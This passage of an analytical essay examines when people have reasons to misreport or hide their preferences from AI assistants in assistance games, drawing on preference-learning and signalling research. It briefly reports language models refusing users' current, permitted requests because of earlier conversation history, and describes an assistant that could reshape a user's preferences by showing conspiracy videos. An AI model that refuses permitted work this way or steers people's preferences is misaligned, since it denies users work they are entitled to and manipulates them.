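The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and compared expert and instructive demonstrations on the same weights, in versions of the problem with 3 and with 10 features. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward lost when the robot acts on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. They also measured how much the paths predicted by the inferred and true weights differed (KL divergence), and how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure (p < 0.0001).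 On the two secondary measures the advantage was larger with 3 features, which they took to mean that fewer features are easier to teach.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot assumed the person to be. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from it. One that assumes near-perfect behaviour is also hard to teach, because many θs share the same best path and the person has no way to show the robot which is theirs. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed a level of competence between these extremes.

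The simulated person had an advantage over real people because it was programmed with knowledge of how the robot learns. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, studied what people do without that knowledge. Online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the right one, and others were paid according to how well a partner did after watching them. The partner could have identified the goal just by seeing them reach it, but the participants who were teaching still chose a path that ruled out the other goals early more often than those paid for reaching the goal, on average 1.8 times out of three compared with 1.05.

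In a second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues fed both sets of paths to a standard learning algorithm, which assumes that the paths come from someone just doing the task. It inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the demonstrations, even though they violated that assumption. The demonstrators thought they were teaching another person, so the experiment doesn't establish how people would teach a machine. It does suggest that people already do what the incentive in Theorem 3 favours, without being able to calculate it.

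### Is a teaching signal a lie?

The person at 0.49 who makes one of each is imitating someone at 0.5. That looks at least a little dishonest.

Making a paperclip can't be a lie on the traditional definition, because a lie is a statement and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement requires conventional signs, such as words or a nod. But people can deceive without statements, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag so that a thief will think they are going away. And an assistant's signal model assigns a meaning to every act, much as a dictionary does for words. So it is fairer to treat making the paperclip as a report and ask whether that report is a lie.

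What the report means at face value depends on what the assistant expects. If the assistant expects people to teach it, one of each means "between 41/92 and 51/92", which is true of this person. The encyclopedia discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". This is literally false, but it isn't a lie if the servant believes the visitor will understand it as "it isn't convenient".

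The case is harder when the assistant expects an expert demonstration. When the person makes one of each, the assistant infers that θ is exactly 0.5. This is false, so the person has misreported and the assistant has believed the misreport. If the person had made two staples, the assistant would have inferred only that θ is below 0.5, which is true. But it would then have acted on an estimate of 0.25, which is 0.24 away from the person's real θ of 0.49, whereas the misreport leaves it only 0.01 away.

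Whether the misreport has misled the assistant depends on how one measures accuracy. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. An assistant that is certain θ is 0.5 gives no probability to the true value, 0.49, so the signal is misleading on the usual measures, which ignore how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, points out that these measures leave out payoffs, and that a receiver may have more to lose from a distorted picture of the payoffs. By that standard the misreport is excellent, because the assistant makes 50 of each, as it would if it knew θ.

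But a misreport is a lie only if the person means the assistant to believe something false. Here the person wants it to believe that they value the two products about equally, which is true. The assistant adds the false precision because its signal model doesn't allow for a person who is trying to teach it.

One way to check whether a signal is a lie is to imagine that somebody tells the assistant the true θ immediately after the report. The person at 0.49 in the paperclip example loses nothing, because the assistant still makes 50 of each, so their signal isn't a lie. The office worker who likes 20 °C and reports 16 °C to get the better of a colleague is lying, because the thermostat would go back to 22 °C if it were given the true preference, and the report would have gained them nothing.

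People who train learning agents with rewards do something similar. Ho and Griffiths describe a study by James MacGlashan and colleagues in which people gave a beginner a high reward for a fairly good move, but gave an expert a low or even negative reward for the same move. People seem to mean these rewards as comments on whether the learner is heading in the right direction, and a learner that takes them that way is not deceived. If the rewards were instead reports of how much the person liked the move, at least one would be false.

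### The case for calling it misreporting

Someone could object that any departure from what the assistant expects is a misreport, whatever the motive, because the person knowingly behaves differently from the assistant's model of people and the assistant draws a false conclusion. Some philosophers would go further and call it a lie, since they hold that lying requires no intention to deceive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves stress that the demonstrator has an incentive to deviate from the robot's assumptions, and warn that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

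This objection has some force, because a signal that suits one decision can lead to a worse choice in the next. Suppose that after the first batch the assistant has to make 1,000 more items, all of one kind, and gets no further information. For the person at 0.49, 1,000 staples are worth 510 and 1,000 paperclips are worth 490. An assistant that is certain of 0.5 has no reason to prefer either and might as well toss a coin, which gives an average of 500. With the 51 from the earlier rounds, the total is 551. If the person had made two staples at the start, the assistant would have made 90 staples and then 1,000 more, for a total of about 557. The small error that did no harm in the first batch now lowers the average total by about 6.

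A person who knows about the second batch will therefore make two staples. They would be harmed by any confusion they caused, so they have every reason to avoid it, unlike a liar whose lie harms someone else. The objection is right that people who teach sometimes misreport, and that an assistant built to expect experts can end up with false beliefs as a result. This is a reason to build assistants that expect to be taught, though doing so helps only if the assistants can tell when they are being taught.

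It might seem too convenient to say that a signal stops being a misreport once the receiver expects it. Fallis and Lewis discuss female fireflies that imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adjusted to how often the signal comes from a predator, the signal no longer makes their probabilities less accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then sneaky but not deceptive. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* questions whether a false signal stops being deceptive just because everyone has taken into account how others use it.

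Teaching doesn't depend on the answer. A male firefly would be better off if the predator flashed differently, however well he understands the odds. The assistant would not benefit from a different signal, because it shares the person's reward. The shared reward also rules out deception on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's broader definition, which Fallis and Lewis criticise for counting too many signals as deceptive. For Skyrms, a signal misleads if it makes anything false more likely. The signal "one of each" does this even in equilibrium, since it raises the probability that θ is 0.51 as well as the probability that it is 0.49. But to count as deceptive, a signal must also leave the sender better off than if the receiver had known the truth, at the receiver's expense. No signal in an assistance game can meet that condition, because an assistant that knows θ already does what is best for both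 of them.

Martínez describes a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly agree. They use a set of signals halfway between the best achievable for the sender and the best achievable for the receiver. One of these signals sometimes lowers the probability of the true state from 33 to 30 per cent, to the sender's advantage, so it counts as deceptive on Skyrms's definition even though the arrangement as a whole is a reasonable compromise. Martínez argues that we should judge the whole system of signals and responses before we call any one signal manipulative. When the sender and receiver share a reward, we reach the same verdict on the person who makes one of each whether we judge the single signal or the whole system.

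## Which preferences count as the person's true ones

An assistance game takes one person's true preferences, θ, as given and assumes that the person knows them. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, objected that such models assume hardly anything else about people. A real assistant would have to decide what to do when people say one thing and choose another, or when there are things they would rather not know. Jessica Taylor added an example in the comments. People might like apples, or they might not like them but irrationally act as if they did. If the behaviour is the same either way, the assistant cannot learn which is true from any amount of data. Armstrong also feared that an assistant would steer people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Paul Christiano replied that in the usual models the preferences are fixed beforehand and cause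 the reports, so an assistant gains nothing by steering. But he too doubted that anyone could write down such a model of a real person.

The one-person proof assumes that the assistant and the person act on the same preferences, θ. If the assistant acts on one set of preferences and the person decides what to say based on another, the person can have a reason to lie even to an assistant that serves them faithfully.

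### A smoker after an ordinary day

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered. People have immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments, and preferences about which of their motives should govern what they do. Someone trying to smoke less wants to smoke but also wishes not to act on that want.

Suppose an assistant gives this person the number of cigarettes they would want on calm reflection, which is 4 on an ordinary day and 8 on a terrible one. Only the smoker knows what kind of day it was. By evening, a craving adds 3 to either number, so they want 7 or 11. Economists call this gap a *bias*, meaning the difference between the action the person wants and the one the assistant would choose if it knew θ. The person's dissatisfaction again grows with the square of the distance between the number they get and the number they want.

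After an ordinary day, the honest smoker gets 4 cigarettes, three fewer than they want while craving, for a dissatisfaction of 9. If they claim to have had a terrible day, they get 8, one too many, for a dissatisfaction of 1. So they complain about their boss and don't mention the craving, which the assistant would only treat as something to resist. This is a lie, because the smoker wants the assistant to believe something false and would lose by its learning the truth. By their own reflective standard it is also a mistake, as the proof implies, since it leaves them with four cigarettes too many. They lie anyway because they decide what to say while they have the craving.

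A milder craving would have given them no reason to lie. If it added only 1, they would want 5, which is closer to 4 than to 8. They gain from lying only when the craving adds more than 2, half the difference between 4 and 8. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, found the same pattern in a model of saving, where an earlier self sets the rules for a later self who is tempted to spend and who alone knows how much they need the money. With two levels of need, the later self answers honestly under the earlier self's ideal rule as long as the temptation is mild. With a continuous range of needs, even a mild temptation gives the later self a reason to lie under that rule, because they can always claim a slightly greater need.

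One remedy is to give in to the craving a little. If ordinary and terrible days are equally common, the assistant can offer the smoker 5 cigarettes for an ordinary day and 9 for a terrible one. After an ordinary day the smoker wants 7, which is equally far from 5 and 9, so they gain nothing by lying. In return, they get one more cigarette a day than they would choose on reflection. If the craving adds more than 4 cigarettes, keeping the smoker honest this way does more harm than a flat ration of 6, and the assistant should stop asking what kind of day it was. Amador and colleagues prove a similar result for strong temptation.

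The offer works only if the assistant is bound by it, because once the smoker has admitted to an ordinary day, an assistant that serves their reflective preferences would rather hand over 4. The aligned assistant in the original proof did not need to be bound by a promise.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, which tests assistants on 250 scenarios where a user's long-term goal conflicts with something they strongly prefer now. In each scenario, the assistant's own goal matches the user's long-term goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may resist what people say they want for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who gets to define flourishing. Whatever the answers, users who expect an assistant to resist what they want have a reason to hide it.

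### Alice on Sunday and Alice on Monday

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

Alice may change her mind between Sunday and Monday without learning anything new. Suppose that by skipping a burger on Monday, she would lose 6 units of value in pleasure that day and gain 10 in health afterwards, and that she gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now. On Sunday, both effects are in the future, so skipping the burger is worth −3 + 5 = 2, and she resolves to do it. On Monday, the lost pleasure is immediate and gets full weight, so skipping the burger is worth −6 + 5 = −1.

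Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people will generally abandon their best plan in this way unless they discount the future at a constant rate. If Alice halved the value of everything for each day she had to wait, she would value each option half as much on Sunday as on Monday, so she would rank the options the same way on both days. Someone who foresees the problem can choose a plan they will follow, or limit their later choices in advance. Strotz thought that people would limit their choices more often if they were less unsure of what they would later need.

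Alice's request to her assistant is an honest attempt to limit her own choices on Monday. But if the assistant follows whatever preferences she has when she speaks, it will ignore the request on Monday, so she has a reason to lie on Sunday. She can say that she is allergic to something in the burgers. Even if she takes this back on Monday, a cautious assistant that has heard both claims will still believe she is allergic. If the assistant follows her Sunday preferences instead, she has a reason to lie on Monday, and can say that her doctor has changed her diet. Either way, the assistant shares her preferences from only one of the two days.

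The assumption of a "single human" fails here. Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and concluded that it makes no sense to say the consumer should decide without saying which one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to past, present and future selves. But if an assistant averages what these selves report, each has a reason to exaggerate, as in the shared office. Suppose that on Sunday Alice wants to eat 1,800 calories on Monday, but when Monday comes she wants 2,600. If she reports 1,000 on Sunday and 2,600 on Monday, the average is 1,800, which is what she wanted on Sunday.

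People have more to hide from an assistant that can also change what they want. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theory videos to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which he values at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at 100. If the assistant adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it, the total is positive by the third video. The assistant is aligned in one reasonable sense, since it maximises only Bob's own utility. Even so, before he is converted, Bob should keep quiet about the sort of video that might win him over. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues exclude this problem from their repeated game by letting θ change between rounds only in a sequence fixed before play begins. They prove that without this restriction there are fundamental limits on learning to assist.

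Current assistants sometimes side with a user's earlier self without being asked. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six language models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then changed course and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45, with the other models in between. When the same requests came with no history, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 documents. In one public complaint that Yang collected, an engineering student reported that an assistant refused to help choose electrical components while the student was logged in, but gave detailed help with the same request once they had signed out. Yang cautions that the student's history may not have been the cause. Still, someone who has had this happen may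 think about starting afresh, which hides their earlier self from the assistant without a false statement.

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) shows that the earlier self of a person with inconsistent preferences may turn down free information about the future harm from something they consume. Suppose a blood test would tell Alice whether a burger does her 10 units of harm or 20, and each is equally likely. Without the test, Monday's Alice gives half weight to the average harm of 15, which makes it 7.5. That is more than her pleasure of 6, so she doesn't eat the burger. If the test shows 20, she still doesn't eat it. If it shows 10, the harm counts as only 5 and she eats the burger, which Sunday's Alice counts as a loss of 2, so Sunday's Alice would rather not have the test.

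So when the assistant asks about her blood results, Alice can truthfully say that she has none. Ignorance can serve the tempted self as well as a lie. In the experiment in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58 per cent of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. The paper's explanation is that not knowing gave them an excuse. *Strategic ignorance of health risk* suggests that this is why calorie labels on menus do so little.

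### Sincere but mistaken

Most people who don't know their own preferences just haven't tried enough things. Suppose an evening flight is always worth 6 to the traveller from earlier. A night train is worth 10 if they sleep and nothing if they don't, and they would sleep four nights in five, so it is worth 8 on average. They try the train once, lie awake, and tell the assistant that they hate night trains.

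That is a misreport but not a lie, because they believe it. If the assistant believes them, it will book flights from then on, at a loss of 2 per trip. One traveller in five will have this bad first night.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. In each round, the person asks for an option, the assistant decides which option to carry out, and only the person sees how good it was. One assistant in the study always provides whatever the person has requested most often. This works well for someone who knows what they like and occasionally asks for the wrong thing. But if the person always asks for whatever has been best so far, the assistant can settle permanently on the wrong option.

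A better assistant experiments by occasionally rebooking the night train, less and less often over time, so that the traveller gets a fair sample. Chan and colleagues prove that the two will then almost always end up with the best option, provided the traveller most often asks for whatever has the best record.

This still gives the traveller no reason to lie, as long as they and the assistant draw the same conclusions from the same experience. Let x be everything the traveller has experienced, and let g(x) be the action with the highest expected utility given x. If they report some other history x′, they get g(x′), whose expected utility given x can't be higher than that of g(x). But an honest report now gets them only the best action given what they know, which may be very different from f(θ).

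It also matters whether people report their experiences or the conclusions they draw from them. Chan and colleagues consider someone who repeats a request after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone, this person would go on choosing badly a fixed share of the time. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, and if results are simply good or bad, the right assistant can do as well with this person as if it saw the results itself. Someone who slept badly on a night train therefore gives the assistant true and useful information by saying so, while "I hate night trains" is a conclusion from one night.

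### When being known has a price

The original proof also assumed that the person cares only about what the assistant does. Many people also care what it knows about them, much as patients keep things from their doctors. They probably care more about keeping a debt or a rash private than their heating, but this section uses the thermostat example because its numbers are already available.

Suppose an office worker who lectures colleagues about saving energy secretly likes 24 °C. Let μ be the probability that the thermostat assigns to this, and k the embarrassment of having it know for certain. Their utility is now

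u = −(a − 24)² − kμ

A report now changes both the setting a and the belief μ. The proof's inequality covers only the setting, so it no longer determines which report is better. If the thermostat treats reports as true, saying "24" causes the person embarrassment of k and saying "21" causes them discomfort of 9, so anyone with k above 9 will say "21".

Perfect alignment doesn't help. Even if the thermostat had this exact utility as its objective, embarrassment included, it couldn't choose what to believe.

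A thermostat that adjusts for such lies reduces the discomfort they cause. If everyone who likes 24 says "21", the report carries no information, and the room goes to 21.9 °C, as it did under the prior. Someone who likes 24 then suffers 4.41 in discomfort and 0.3k in embarrassment, so lying is better than admitting the preference when k is above 6.3. For any k between 6.3 and 9, honesty and concealment are both equilibria.

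Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, give a similar example, in which a woman chooses between a left-wing and a right-wing blog. She gains 1 from reading the blog she agrees with and loses 1 if her views are fully exposed. In one of the three equilibria, she reads the blog she agrees with and ends up with zero. In the other two, people of both persuasions read the same blog, so the choice doesn't reveal their views. The observer never acts on what it learns, so the misrepresentation can't come from a conflict over actions.

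The office worker who says "21" is lying, but the thermostat has the same utility as the worker, so the lie raises its score too. This is not deception in Skyrms's sense, because it isn't at the receiver's expense. People who only want privacy may not need to lie. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky call people *anonymity-seeking* if they would most like the observer's beliefs to stay unchanged. Such people can decline to answer, provided the assistant infers nothing from their silence.

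Others may also learn about the person from what the assistant does. According to *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011), most people who value privacy will still report truthfully when a single report barely affects the outcome, because the outcome then reveals little about any one of them. This is often the case in a large population. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) calls a mechanism truthful only if telling the truth is still a person's best choice after counting their loss of privacy. When an assistant has only one user, others can trace the outcome to that person, as when a colleague walks into a private office at 24 °C and knows who asked for that temperature.

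### An assistant that counts every wish

A defender of the proof will say that these assistants were not fully aligned, because an assistant with the person's whole utility would count all of the person's desires, including those to have a cigarette, to quit, to find out and to be left alone.

Counting the embarrassment works surprisingly well for the embarrassed office worker, because the thermostat can then decide not to ask. If it asks and everyone answers honestly, the 30 per cent who like 24 each suffer embarrassment of k, an average of 0.3k across the office. If it doesn't ask, they each suffer only 0.3k, an average of 0.09k, but average discomfort is 1.89. Not asking is better once k is above 9, the same point at which people would start lying to a thermostat that sets whatever temperature they report. Nobody has to lie, but those who like 24 sit in a room at 21.9.

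It also helps the traveller, since an assistant that counts their interest in finding out what they like will experiment for them. But they have sincerely said that they hate night trains, and may not enjoy being booked onto another one. If they expect that, they have a reason to lie, for example by claiming to have a bad back.

Whether the smoker has a reason to lie depends on how much weight the assistant gives the craving. If it gives weight w to the craving and 1 − w to the reflective preference, it will choose 3w cigarettes more than the reflective number. At a weight of one third it gives the smoker 5 or 9, the same amounts that kept the smoker honest before. This time it needs no promise, because it prefers to give 5 once it hears that the day was ordinary. With finer gradations between days, the smoker will always have some reason to exaggerate until the craving has full weight. At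 full weight the assistant ignores the wish to quit, so the smoker who made that wish has a reason to mislead it.

Alice is the hardest to help, because "count every wish" doesn't specify how to weigh her wishes on Sunday against her wishes on Monday. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences change. These included satisfying the user's initial preferences, their final ones, their preferences at each moment, or a single privileged set, such as the preferences they hold on reflection. All eight had serious flaws. Most could reward the assistant for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want, and the others were too cautious. One of the cautious objectives allows only behaviour that every version of the person likes at least as much as having no help, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

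An assistant can at least give people an honest way to bind themselves. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a system's architecture and told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Strotz would have allowed such arrangements if they took effect far enough in the future, because he trusted people to judge fairly between two of their future selves, but not between their present and future selves. However, John presents evidence in *When Commitment Fails* that people who misjudge their own inconsistency frequently choose commitments that harm them. Alice doesn't need to invent an allergy if the assistant honours the request she made on Sunday, but on Monday she can still falsely tell it that her doctor has changed the diet.

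## When the assistant misreads how people signal

The smoker had a reason to lie because the assistant served their reflective preferences and not their craving. A person can also have a reason to lie when the assistant serves the right preferences but misunderstands what the person tells it about them. The simplest case is the thermostat that lowers every request by two degrees. Perhaps its developers expected office workers to exaggerate and gave it a signal model in which "26" means 24.

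Let g(m) be the action the assistant takes after the report m, so the person's utility is u(g(m), θ). The one-person proof assumed g = f, where f picks each person's ideal action. If g differs from f but some report still leads to f(θ), telling the truth is a best choice only if g(θ) is as good for the person as f(θ). Otherwise, the person does better with a report m for which g(m) = f(θ). For this thermostat, g(m) = m − 2 and f(θ) = θ, so the best report is θ + 2, which is a *compensating misreport* but not a lie.

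Sometimes no report leads to the ideal action. Suppose the assistant subtracts 2 from every request and the dial stops at 28. A person who likes 27 would have to ask for 29, so they ask for 28 and get 26. Everyone else who likes 26 or more also asks for 28 and gets 26.

### A walk across the grass

People who teach by doing can run into the same trouble. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn, by watching a person, whether it may also walk on the grass. It starts out treating both answers as equally likely. If the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, and someone who is simply walking takes each half the time. Someone who is teaching always takes the grass in that case, because only that shows it is allowed.

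The robot sees the person on the pavement. If it is a *literal learner*, which assumes that people are simply walking, it calculates

P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A learner that expects to be taught infers that a person who didn't mind the grass would have walked on it. It replaces the last 0.5 with 0 and becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

When a person's grass is forbidden, one crossing on the pavement is enough to convince the learner that expects teaching. The literal learner needs more crossings. Its probability for "forbidden" rises to 4/5 after two, 8/9 after three and 32/33 after five.

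A person whose grass is fine to walk on can prove it to either learner by walking on it once. The learners differ if the person stays off the grass, perhaps because they are wearing new shoes. The literal learner still gives the truth a probability of 1/3, and seeing the person walk on the grass the next day will correct it. The learner that expects teaching has ruled the truth out. If it then sees the person on the grass, Bayes' rule is undefined, because the learner has already discarded the only explanation.

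### Which mistake is safer

One way to compare the pairings is to take the squared error of the robot's probability for "forbidden" after a single crossing and average it over the two possible truths.

| | Person simply walks | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Learner that expects teaching | 0.250 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game in which person and robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be a person who simply acts and R₀ the literal learner, which is the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the learner that is the best response to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

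U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching the literal learner, by definition, works at least as well as ignoring it. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a person who simply acts. The result allows for a good deal of human irrationality, because the person only has to teach in a way that is no worse than not teaching.

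A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that looks for lessons where there are none. But which robot is better overall depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the robot that expects teaching has the lower average error once more than 60 per cent of people teach. The benefit of matching the learner to the teacher can also be large. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports simulations in which a teacher paired with a learner that expected teaching scored 0.62 after 100 demonstrations per goal, while a naive teacher paired with a literal learner scored 0.15.

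### What real teachers did

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some people just did the task and others demonstrated it for a learner. Sixty participants earned two cents per point, and reaching the goal was worth ten points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or not, so there were eight possible reward functions. Milli and Dragan fed the participants' paths to two simulated robots, which started with equal probabilities for all eight and ended by selecting the most probable one. The literal robot assumed that people tend to choose moves that earn more. The other robot assumed that people also value a move for how much it raises the probability the literal robot assigns to the true reward function.

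As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were teaching, though the difference was not significant. Based on these data, a designer would choose the literal robot for either kind of person.

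This doesn't refute the theorem, because its first step requires a robot that responds in the best way to how people really teach, and the robot in the test responded to a model of how they teach. When simulated teachers followed that model exactly, that robot comfortably outperformed the literal robot.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the real teachers were acting literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the participants who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those who were supposed to teach. In a simulated group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot designed for teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles from move to move. A fifty-fifty mix fitted the group best, but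 individuals differed widely, and simulating those differences again lowered the robot's accuracy to 90 per cent.

Even at 90 per cent, however, it would have beaten the literal robot. Real teachers must also depart from the model in a way that Milli and Dragan did not identify, and that for some reason hurts the literal robot less. They consider this robustness to unknown departures the better argument for literal learners.

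Giving the robot the mixed model, which predicts people's moves much better than either pure one, made no difference when Milli and Dragan tried it. They also prove that a better model of behaviour can lead to worse inferences. In their example, three people of one kind and six of another each send one of three signals. Only the first kind sends A, only the second kind sends C, and a third of each kind sends B. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts the signals best. But a learner that uses it and starts by assuming the two kinds are equally common will treat B as uninformative, although two of the three people who sent it belong to the second kind. With a worse model, in which the second kind sends B two-thirds of the time, the same learner arrives at the correct odds of two to one. The worse model gives the right answer because its error cancels out the error in the learner's prior,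 so the example is more a warning about correcting one assumption at a time than a reason to prefer bad models.

### When the person can correct for the error

Someone who deals with one robot may care less about averages than about whether they can get it to do the right thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this argument to defend robots that expect teaching. In their block game, a literal robot with a low prior for the wide shape never builds it, so a person who wants that shape has no report m with g(m) = f(θ). A robot that expects teaching builds whichever shape the person signals.

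The robot that expects teaching can fail people who don't know about the signals. Suppose the prior for the wide shape is 20 per cent, and people place their blocks without trying to teach the robot. The literal robot fails the 20 per cent who want the wide shape. The robot that expects teaching gets all of those right, but it misreads the half of the others who happen to start at the side, so it fails 40 per cent of people overall. It therefore does worse on average, as Milli and Dragan's ranking implies. But everyone it fails can get the right shape next time by starting on top, whereas the people the literal robot fails can do nothing about it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their case with proofs and simulations, which don't show whether real people would discover the signals.

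The person also needs a report that distinguishes them from people with different preferences. That is why the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment was easiest to teach when it assumed its teacher was moderately competent.

Assuming that people sometimes make mistakes can help an assistant tell their preferences apart. Consider a thermostat with two buttons, in a room that starts at 22 °C each morning, where one press moves the temperature a degree up or down. A person who likes 23 and a person who likes 27 both want "up", so the thermostat can't distinguish them if it assumes no mistakes, but it can if it assumes fewer mistakes when more comfort is at stake. Suppose β, which measures how reliably people choose well, is 0.1, and discomfort is the squared distance from the preferred temperature. The person who likes 27 then has an 88 per cent chance of pressing "up" each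 morning, and the person who likes 23 has a 60 per cent chance. If the thermostat starts with equal odds on the two, three mornings of "up" give 27 a probability of 76 per cent, while two of "up" and one of "down" give 23 a probability of 61 per cent. The person who likes 23 can therefore make the thermostat favour the correct temperature by pressing the wrong button once.

Few people would work that out, and real models of how people signal go wrong in less regular ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead, so they head for a nearby reward without noticing a much better one further off. A robot that assumes roughly rational behaviour infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse. In the paper's tests, this kind of wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrational behaviour did when the robot knew about it. *Choice Set Misspecification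 in Reward Inference* (2021) looks at mistakes about which options the person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because they didn't see the almonds, a robot that thinks they saw both will wrongly infer that they rejected the almonds. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the one that is worst under their true preferences, and learns the opposite of what they like. Other mistakes about the options make no difference on average.

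Chatbots have made errors of this kind too. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models of that time with a large set of real human decisions. The models expected people to choose more sensibly than they do. An assistant that makes this error may treat the first hotel someone clicked on as their considered favourite.

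Someone who doesn't know exactly how the assistant misreads them can't work out which false report would correct the error, and a guess may make things worse. They can instead tell the assistant more, for example that they clicked on the first hotel in the list or never saw the almonds. In the simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), learning from more explicit, literal language always helped, however good the learner was at inferring what was implied. The simulations used a small artificial vocabulary, but being more explicit seems to be sound advice for ordinary speech too.

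Lying to offset the assistant's misreading isn't always worth the trouble. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that an adversary could construct tiny biases in behaviour that make the inferred preferences arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the assistant's model of how people signal, so a nearly correct model leaves the person little to correct.

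A compensating misreport that works for one person can also make an assistant misread others. Suppose half the users of the thermostat know that it subtracts two degrees and ask for two degrees more than they want, while the other half ask for what they want. The developers compare people's requests with the temperatures at which they were comfortable, and find that, on average, people like the room one degree cooler than they ask for. They change the thermostat to subtract one degree. The room is now a degree too warm for users who compensate and a degree too cold for those who tell the truth. If nobody had compensated, the developers would have learned from the data that the thermostat should subtract nothing.

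If the half of users who know about the subtraction adjust their requests and the developers repeat the exercise, the subtraction halves each time, and eventually everybody does best by reporting the truth. But if all users compensate, the developers will find that two degrees is still the right amount to subtract. This harms nobody until a newcomer sets the dial to the temperature they actually want.

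### Learning how people signal

An assistant might not have to choose between literal and teaching models if it can work out how each person is using their words. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had people advise imaginary tourists on picking mushrooms. An adviser could give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red one, or a description of what a feature was worth, such as "spotted: +1". Instructions are best if the tourist will visit only the patch in view, and descriptions are best if the tourist will go on to patches the adviser can't see. The researchers' listener model inferred from each piece of advice what the mushrooms were worth and how far ahead the adviser was thinking.

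With 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, this listener would have earned an average of 0.94 per choice in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Two listeners that made a fixed assumption about how far ahead people think would have earned 0.83 and 0.91. Both still beat the literal listener, unlike the robot that expected teaching in the tile experiment. Most of the gain came from instructions, because a literal listener learns little from them that it can use elsewhere.

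The advisers were also more truthful than the theory predicted. The literal listener chose its mushrooms somewhat randomly, so an adviser could make it pick spotted ones more reliably by saying "spotted: +2" when the truth was +1. This compensating misreport would have benefited the tourist, yet people regularly chose the true description. They may not have realised that exaggerating would help, because they received no feedback on what the tourists did. Sumers and colleagues still conclude that a listener could safely infer more from people's descriptions than theirs did.

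Laidlaw and colleagues learned the signal model for their Minecraft assistant from recordings. Five people built houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player as a helper. The researchers then compared eight models of a human builder, of which three show the pattern:

| Builder | Error in predicting people's moves | House complete after 3 minutes | House complete after 20 minutes |
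|---|---|---|---|
| Model that seeks the most reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Model that imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
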